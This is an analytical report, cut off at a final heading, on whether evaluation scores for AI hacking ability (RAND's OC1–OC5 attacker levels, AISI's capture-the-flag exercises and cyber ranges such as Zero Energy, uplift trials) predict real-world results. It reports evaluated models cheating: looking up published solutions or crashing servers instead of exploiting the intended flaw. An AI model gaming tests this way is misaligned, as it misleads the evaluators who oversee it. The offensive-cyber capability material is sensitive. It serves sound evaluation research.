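# Do real-world results bear out test-based estimates of AI hacking ability?

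## What does it mean to say that an AI system has reached an attacker's level?

AI systems that read, write and run code can also search software for security flaws, and some can exploit the flaws they find. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test this ability. They often report that a system, or a person using it, can do what an amateur hacker, a criminal group or a state's cyber unit can do. Such a statement is a test-based estimate, meaning an attacker's level inferred from scores in controlled evaluations. Checking whether the inference was right requires looking at events outside those evaluations.

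A test designer might write a small online shop with a mistake in its login page, put a line of secret text behind the login, and give a model an hour to fetch the text. Outside such a test, a model might read the source code of a library that hundreds of millions of phones use to display pictures and point out a mistake that its maintainers had overlooked for years.

Skill at spotting mistakes in code helps with both the exercise and the picture library. In the exercise, the designer has guaranteed that the code contains an exploitable mistake, and a script confirms the right answer within a second. Nobody can give that guarantee for the picture library. Much of what looks wrong in real code is harmless, and a maintainer has to read the report and agree before the find counts for much. A confirmed find is a real-world outcome, meaning a result on software or systems that nobody built or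 altered to test the AI, and which someone other than the AI has confirmed. It is not yet an attack, because the model has not broken into any phone, and confirming the flaw does not establish whether anyone could use it to do so.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not permit. The CVE Program's *Terminology*, the glossary of an international effort to catalogue such flaws, counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (someone tampers with data) or availability (a service stops working). The US standards institute NIST has broader definitions, quoted by the coordination centre CERT/CC, which include weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls, such as a help desk that resets passwords without checking who is calling.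 Attackers use both software flaws and procedural weaknesses, but tests of AI systems mostly cover flaws in code.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. The research organisation RAND (2024) uses the term in roughly this way. Google's threat analysts use it more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and reports 90 of them for 2025. If a model finds an unknown browser flaw and the maintainers fix it before anyone exploits it, the model has found a zero-day in RAND's sense, but the flaw isn't included in Google's count.

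An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that many users have not yet patched. Attackers who rely on n-days don't have to find the flaws themselves, because the public notice, and often the patch, shows them where to look. The security company Flashpoint reported in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* that the average time between public disclosure and observed exploitation had fallen from 745 days to 44. More than 80 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities tracked over four years were n-days, according to *Forget zero-days*, TechRadar's news report on the analysis.

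Finding a vulnerability, proving it is real and using it to gain something are separate tasks. A proof of concept is an input or program that shows the vulnerability is real, for instance by crashing the software. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something. RAND (2017), an older study of the trade in vulnerabilities, mentions gains such as accessing other parts of a system, running one's own code and acting as an administrator. But the term is used loosely. The definition from BSA, a software industry association, includes sample code that merely causes unintended behaviour, so a crash would qualify. When someone announces that an AI system "wrote an exploit", it is therefore worth asking what the exploit obtained.

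Researchers who find a flaw in other people's software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor privately, then the vendor and finder agree on a date, sometimes through a third party, and publish together. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, they typically leave out critical details such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an attack. Some organisations also run bug bounties, which pay or credit outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities.

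Published flaws commonly get a CVE number, a unique identifier that lets people know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers, each within its own field. A count of CVE numbers therefore includes only catalogued flaws, and it misses some kinds almost entirely. The operator can repair a flaw in one company's website or in a misconfigured router, and CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that public disclosure is less common in such cases.

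Severity ratings need similar care. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, the guide to these scores from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, warns that the scale does not measure risk. When a vendor publishes no details about a flaw, the database's staff assume the worst case and assign a 10.0, so a flaw can be labelled "critical" because information about it is missing.

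### RAND's five operational capacities

The most detailed public scale of attacker levels comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the definitions unchanged.

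| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Means at the start | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
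| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (insiders have far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
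| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The levels classify operations, so the same attacker can work at several levels. An experienced hacker who launches untargeted attacks is working at OC1. The leading cyber nations can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, by RAND's estimate, and reserve OC5 for a few. The levels' short titles are only examples, and when a title and its definition differ, RAND goes by the definition.

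The steps between levels are also uneven. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, with one person still doing the work, and then a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, while the staff grows tenfold. The budget column understates the full cost at the top of the scale because it covers "the specific operation" and leaves out the infrastructure that a state has already built. RAND put criminal gangs and disloyal employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although an insider may have no hacking skill.

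RAND made the scale for defenders. A company that wants to protect a model picks the operations it fears and looks up the security it would need. Grading an AI system is a different use, and it is possible only because the levels are defined by comparison. An operation belongs at OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months with the stated means, so one novice with an AI system could in principle qualify.

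### How much of a level is finding flaws?

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to a company's model weights. For each method, it asked its experts how likely a single operation at each attacker level would be to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. One of the methods is finding and exploiting an individual zero-day. The comparison below shows it beside five others, with RAND's scores of 1 to 5 converted to the probabilities they represent.

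| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Social engineering (deceiving people) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
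| Reaching networks with no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting an agent hired by the target | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

These scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and the experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two levels above. The ability to find and exploit a zero-day separates OC3 from OC2 quite well but doesn't separate OC5 from OC4. Across RAND's full list, the scores for six attacks rise by two points between OC4 and OC5: reaching isolated networks, defeating physical access controls, armed break-ins, getting an agent hired, putting pressure on the organisation, and exploiting access that the organisation itself has approved. Only the first is mainly a technical problem, and a model that is very good at reading source code would help an attacker little with most of the others.

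Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the listed attacks are single techniques and that a real campaign typically chains several. The Oracle case in Google's review shows some of the other work involved. From August 2025 at the latest, attackers exploited a zero-day flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a business software package, weeks before a patch was available. In late September, someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion brand sent mass emails to executives at many organisations, alleging the theft of their data. Besides exploiting the flaw, the attackers had to pick victims, work inside their systems, and find the people to threaten.

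The use of a zero-day also doesn't show who found it. Charrier and colleagues write that only the best-resourced groups used to have such exploits. For 2025, however, they attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, and they attributed nine to financially motivated groups. A customer with enough money can now benefit from skills that nobody on its staff has.

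### How evaluators test AI systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, designers hide a short secret text, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses, and the model succeeds by submitting it. Evaluators use these exercises so much because they are cheap and scored automatically, but each one has a solution that its designer put there.

Flaw-reproduction tests use more realistic software. The model gets an old version of a real program, usually with some description of a vulnerability that has since been fixed, and has to produce an input that triggers it.

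In exploit-building tests, the model starts from a flaw and has to use it to gain something, such as a protected file or control of the machine. Results depend heavily on which of the software's normal defences the evaluators leave on.

A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can attempt a multi-step attack, from a first foothold to a final objective, while evaluators record how far it gets. Ranges test planning and persistence better than single exercises do, but a range without active defenders cannot show whether the model would have avoided detection.

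Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's results. One group works with the AI system, and a comparable group does the same tasks without it. RAND ran a study of human uplift before Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

In all of these, the score measures the model together with its harness, the software that supplies tools, splits up the work and checks results. A better harness or a larger computing budget can raise the score even when the model is unchanged.

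### From a score to a level

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 exercises that each took experienced professionals about a day. Someone else could repeat both measurements. The evaluator then reasons that the model is as skilled as an experienced professional, that OC3 operations employ such professionals, and that a person with the model can therefore act at the OC3 level. Some AI developers' risk thresholds encourage this kind of reasoning.

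The last step, from solving test tasks to operating at an attacker's level, is unproved. It requires the skill to carry over to real software, where there may be no solution to find. The operation must also have everything else in the OC3 row of RAND's definitions, including months of sustained work and major attack infrastructure. A success on real software can support the first condition without supporting the second.

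There is a serious argument that the second condition matters less for AI. Much of the difference between the levels is staff, and anyone who can run one copy of a capable model can run ten or a hundred if they can pay for the computing. If each copy does a professional's work, headcount is no longer the obstacle it was when RAND drew up its scale. The argument looks strongest for OC3, because most of the people in that level's definition are information-security professionals. It is weaker for OC4, because extra copies of a model do not provide legal cover or an agent inside the target's office.

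The same score can overstate what a model would achieve against a chosen, well-defended target and understate the harm from someone who uses it against many targets. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and the model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. Retries improve those odds but give defenders more chances to notice the attack. RAND's probabilities, however, concern one operation against one target. An attacker who has a 20 per cent chance against any single company, and does not care which one it breaches, has an 89 per cent chance of getting into at least one of ten, again if the attempts are independent.

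The phrase "has reached OC3" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the AI system can carry out an OC3 operation by itself, that a novice can do so with its help, or only that it performs one technique as well as the professionals in such an operation would. An exercise score most directly tests the claim about one technique. Evaluators need human participants to test the claim about novices, and they need to watch the system run an entire operation to test whether it can do so alone.

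## Which attacker levels have tests assigned to AI systems?

Most evaluators do not use RAND's scale. They report how hard an exercise was, how long it would have taken a person, which simulated network a model took over, or which danger category the model's developer assigned it. Readers have to infer the operational capacity (OC) level from these results. The clearest exception is a set of risk models from the research organisation SaferAI, which use OC levels explicitly.

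### Skill levels and task lengths

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its capture-the-flag exercises by the skill they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

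"Expert" here describes the difficulty of a single exercise, so the score supports claims about individual techniques but not about the work of a whole OC3 team.

AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of exercise at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It defines an exercise's length as the time a human expert would need, and checks how often the model solves exercises of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest.

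In November 2025 the institute calculated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the earlier rate the horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model keeps the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

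Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI had too few long exercises to tell how far the two models' horizons extended or whether they marked a new, faster trend. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI's hours are not comparable to the days and months in RAND's table because they measure an expert's time, while RAND's OC1 attacker has several days and little expertise. An amateur might be unable to complete an exercise that takes an expert 12 hours, however many days he spent on it.

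### Simulated break-ins

The institute also tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had gained access to the network. AISI declined to say whether it could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

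A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to separate the two models reliably on The Last Ones. If both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Small improvements on each step also add up to large differences over a long chain. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3 per cent of the time would finish three runs in ten, and one that got each step right 98.4 per cent of the time would finish six.

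On 1 December 2026, AISI reported a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and deliberately planted no route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

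Each model started on a machine with standard attack tools and a network connection but no login details. It was told only its objective, which was to obtain the scrambled password (the hash) of the administrator account that controls the research department's Windows systems. The simulated company administered its office, management and research systems separately, signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and ran automatic protection on its computers.

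GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, though it may still fail sometimes. The five hours reported in headlines was the time for the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

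Those figures fit within RAND's definition of OC1, which allows an amateur several days and $1,000, but they don't show that an amateur could have done the same. The $168 is what OpenAI charges for its public model, whereas AISI tested a version with the cyber safeguards disabled. The models also had a better starting position than AISI had planned. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise", whereas RAND's OC1 attacker starts with no access.

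The range was easier than a well-run company in other ways too. Nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy also lacked the careless users and forgotten old servers that real companies have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

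Haigh wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that it provides no evidence a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided, as Diario TI reports.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a wider set of targets. The team, at Fudan University in China, assembled 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks contained antivirus software, monitoring or honeypots (decoys that alert the defender when someone touches them). The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the tasks that start from a foothold inside a network.

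The same model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Part of the contrast arises because the web tasks include a stage that The Last Ones leaves out. Given only an application's address, a model has to find the hidden pages and inputs where an attack might work, and the systems often missed them. They also triggered honeypots, left warning signs for defenders and performed inconsistently from run to run. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, although GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved Zero Energy.

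### The developers' own categories

OpenAI grades the cyber risk of its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities. The highest category is Critical, followed by High. In December 2025 the company announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It cited a capture-the-flag test on which GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. A year later OpenAI had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in Critical, according to Diario TI.

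Axios described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI nevertheless launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards, in mid-November 2026. The category apparently describes what the model could do without those safeguards, so readers can't use it to predict what an ordinary customer will be able to do with the product. Neither label identifies a kind of attacker, so a reader could take Critical to mean OC3, OC4 or something outside RAND's scale.

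Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the risk was rising mainly because the models could work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks practical. But he said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." AISI has not tested this claim on its ranges, which have no defenders.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines this exchange. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release may mean that high test scores don't carry over to real attacks, but safeguards or a lack of willing attackers would explain it equally well.

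### Do unskilled people gain from AI help?

None of these results shows what a person can do with a model. AISI commissioned RAND to test this, and the results appeared in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). The study recruited 157 participants, both novices and people with technical backgrounds, and randomly assigned half to work with AI tools and half without. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

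AI access generally did not change, to a statistically significant degree, whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate for novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the rate for technical participants was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and the researchers suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work throughout. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Those differences were not statistically significant either, and comparing only finishers can mislead because AI may also change who finishes.

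The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near one half, the difference between groups has a margin of error of roughly ±16 percentage points, and the margin is wider for novices alone. Aguirre and colleagues therefore provide no good evidence either that AI lifted amateurs to a higher level or that it couldn't. The models they used were also about a year old when GPT-6.2 Astra appeared.

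### From a benchmark score to a named level

SaferAI's approach starts from the attacker. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, among them ransomware attacks by an OC3 group and the disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group. For each scenario they calculated

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

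Suppose that 50 groups each make four attempts a year, that 10 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $40 million. If AI help raises the attempts to six and the success rate to 15 per cent, it becomes $90 million, although there are no more attackers than before and no single attack does more harm. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

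To estimate the real changes, the researchers first set baseline values for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and threat reports. Experts then judged how each factor would change if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which is based on bug bounties. A simulation drew many random combinations from the experts' ranges to estimate the spread of possible damage.

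For seven of the nine scenarios, the calculation showed more expected damage with the AI systems of the time than without them. It did not show AI consistently helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. Novices had larger gains in RAND's trial, but that result was too uncertain to establish that AI helps less skilled attackers more.

The method states explicitly how it gets from a test score to an estimate of harm, but that step still relies on expert opinion. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. To scale up, the team had language models simulate experts, and one human reviewer checked their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the human ones, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They assume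 an OC3 group and estimate how much more damage it would do with AI, but they never claim that an AI system has reached an OC level.

### Why a score may be too low

A small token budget can make a test greatly understate what a model can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep its time horizons comparable across models, and it acknowledges that this understates recent models' abilities. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest exercises under this limit, and in every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI's ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that level.

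Each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount to the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a review of what evaluators learn by reading the full record of a run instead of only its result. Mistakes in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures on some benchmarks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10 per cent. In one suite, a scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16 per cent. Most of these examples come from general tests of AI agents, so the effects may be larger or smaller for hacking, but evaluators can clearly mistake a weak harness for a weak model.

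Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines an exercise fails it whatever its ability. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the help people got from safeguarded products. Zero Energy measured models with the cyber safeguards off, which is one reason the two results do not directly conflict.

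### Why a score may be too high

Besides the guarantee that a solution exists, some tests give the model hints. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of hints by telling the systems, for instance, which web pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack, or how a network was laid out. With hints, GPT-5.5's success rate roughly doubled on the web tasks, from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent, and rose from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent inside networks.

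Some models find a way around the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reports that it searched its old test records and found models that had looked up published solutions online. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with requests instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes similar attempts by every model the institute checked. Over 475 runs each, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. The institute's staff read the records by hand before publishing a score, which protects against cheating that a check of the final flag alone would miss. To the best of their knowledge,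 no model has cheated successfully in a published result.

The lack of defenders probably matters most for claims about whole operations, and the published range results don't show how large the effect is. AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models' technical ability, but their success rate could be lower against a company with an alert security team.

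### What the estimates imply on RAND's scale

The readings in the third column below are inferences from RAND's definitions. Apart from SaferAI's team, the evaluators did not make them.

| Estimate | Level that the source names | Plausible reading | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Mythos Preview on expert exercises | Expert task | Single techniques at the standard of a professional in an OC3 team | A complete operation; targets with no known solution |
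| AISI: Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | None | The work of one capable professional (OC2) after entry | Initial access; defenders |
| AISI: the Astra models on Zero Energy | None | The technical core of an OC3 intrusion after entry | Initial access; a security team; months of sustained work |
| OpenAI's Critical category, as reported by Diario TI | None | OC3 or above, depending on the reader | A stated type of attacker |
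| Aguirre and colleagues: novices with AI | Skill tiers | No demonstrated change of level | A larger trial; 2026 models |
| Murray and colleagues: nine scenarios | OC levels, including OC3 and OC4 | Existing attackers do more damage | A claim that AI itself reaches the level |

The strongest estimate here supports the claim that an AI system has close to OC3 skill inside an unmonitored network. No estimate supports the claim that an AI system can carry out a complete OC4 operation.

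### Four predictions

If the higher estimates are right, their consequences should be visible outside the tests.

1. *AI finds serious unknown flaws in well-tested software.* Expert-level scores imply this, provided that the skill survives without an assurance that there is something to find. There is an early sign in the work of Liu and colleagues, whose test systems came across a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular AI image tool, that was not part of the benchmark.

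2. *AI turns such flaws into working exploits.* Tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure this ability directly. RAND's experts rated an OC3 operation much likelier than an OC2 one to find and exploit a zero-day, so regular success at both of the first two predictions would support an OC3 reading for that technique.

3. *AI completes intrusions into defended organisations.* Zero Energy points towards this without testing it. The prediction requires a real target, a way in from outside, and defenders who have a chance to respond.

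4. *AI lets unskilled people do what used to take skilled groups.* RAND's trial gives this the weakest support of the four, although it used older, safeguarded models. Much depends on who can get a capable model that doesn't refuse. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, according to Diario TI. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it cautions that this does not predict whether they will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

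## When does a real-world result confirm or contradict such an estimate?

Any of these four predictions could seem to come true or fail for reasons that have little to do with an AI system's abilities. A company might announce one success and not disclose 50 failures. A capable system might cause no attacks because the people who have it don't want to attack anyone. A result supports a test-based estimate only if that result would have been less likely if the estimate were wrong. To judge that, readers need to know how far a finding got and how the finder obtained it.

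### The stages of a finding

| Stage | What has happened | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The AI system has pointed to code that looks flawed | Nothing about skill until someone checks |
| Reproduced | Someone, or the system itself, has triggered the fault, usually with a proof of concept | The fault exists under the conditions of that run |
| Confirmed by an outsider | The maintainer or another independent party agrees that it is a vulnerability | The system can find real flaws in this kind of software |
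| Rated for severity | Someone has estimated the harm that exploitation could do | The flaw would matter if an attacker could use it |
| Exploitable | Someone has built an exploit that works against the software's normal defences | Whoever built it, person or AI, can turn such a flaw into a gain |
| Exploited | An attacker has used the flaw on a real target | The flaw was useful in an attack; the attacker's level depends on the rest of the operation |

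Findings can skip stages. Attackers sometimes exploit flaws that no outsider has confirmed, and vendors often rate the severity of flaws that nobody has tried to exploit.

Research on fuzzing shows how much can go wrong in the early stages. A fuzzer feeds a program many malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Its users, like people who test language models, have to decide what to count. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reran the tests of a fuzzer called MemLock. For one program, they could reproduce the claimed crashes only after artificially lowering a memory limit, which the original paper had not mentioned. On three programs, MemLock produced many more "unique crashes" than an older fuzzer, AFL, but when the team traced the crashes to their causes, MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four.

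A CVE number doesn't prove that a bug is real either. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 CVEs claimed in 35 fuzzing papers. Maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43 per cent of them and ignored 20 per cent. Another 11 per cent were invalid, and 26 per cent were still "reserved", meaning the number had been assigned but the details were not public. Six of the numbers referred to a single bug, which the program's maintainers never acknowledged.

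An ignored report can still describe a real fault, because some of the projects had been abandoned for years. Maintainers also tended to ignore memory leaks in programs that run briefly and never face an outside attacker. Those leaks were real faults but hardly a threat, so severity and exploitability each need a separate check.

Confirming the prediction that AI finds serious unknown flaws requires flaws that outsiders have verified and rated for severity. Confirming the prediction about exploits requires a working exploit. The other two predictions concern whole intrusions and the people who carry them out, so a flaw is not enough to confirm them, even if attackers have exploited it.

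### What a fair check has to establish

What a result proves depends on how many attempts there were, how the targets were chosen, whether the system had the source code, what people contributed, which model and harness were used, whether the finding was new, and who checked it.

The computing budget counts as part of the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes 84 searches by seven models in the core of Windows. Grok found 18 flaws in its first million tokens of output per search, six in the second million and one in the third. Extrapolating from the first million tokens alone would overestimate how many flaws a longer search would find.

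The choice of targets can make a system look more broadly capable than it is. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classifies flaws by how exposed their type is to discovery by AI, and notes that AI developers concentrate their searches on the exposed types. Those types make up 17.3 per cent of the CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026, but 36.3 per cent for firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software. A long list of finds from such firms may therefore be weak evidence of a system's ability to find the types of flaw that AI developers look for less.

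Access to source code matters because many attackers don't have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, warned that results on source code do not reliably transfer to targets whose code is hidden. In the Windows experiment, models found flaws in compiled programs, which shows that missing source code is no longer an absolute barrier. But the best model found 116 flaws and the worst found four, so a result with source code still can't substitute for one without it.

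Human help is often hard to see in the final result. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap models could rediscover 95 flaws that the security company AISLE says its AI systems found. Each model was told which one to seven files to examine, with a median total of 911 lines. With that help, the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws. Choosing the right files in a large project is a substantial part of finding a flaw, so a person who does this for an AI system has helped considerably, even if the system does the rest alone.

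The same experiment makes it harder to credit the model for a find. None of the ten models tested was a leading one, and all ran in the same simple harness. When a company announces a find, the harness or the choice of files may have mattered most, and another model might have done as well. Published credits don't show how much each part contributed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* splits each CVE equally among its credited finders, which prevents double counting, but the finders may not have contributed equally.

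Studies also need to define what counts as a new finding. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test built on real mobile apps, calls a finding "previously unreported" if it was absent from the public record and the team had not reported it before. This definition excludes one flaw in an ownCloud app that already had a CVE number, but it cannot exclude flaws that someone else knew about privately. In tests on older flaws, a system might look up the answer, so *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses vulnerabilities whose specific solutions were not public.

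Claims about an attacker's level also need to state what the attacker could do before using AI, because the same exploit might raise a novice by a level but save an OC4 team only a few hours. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the actor, the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck that AI removes and the human work that remains.

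### How many of the reports are real?

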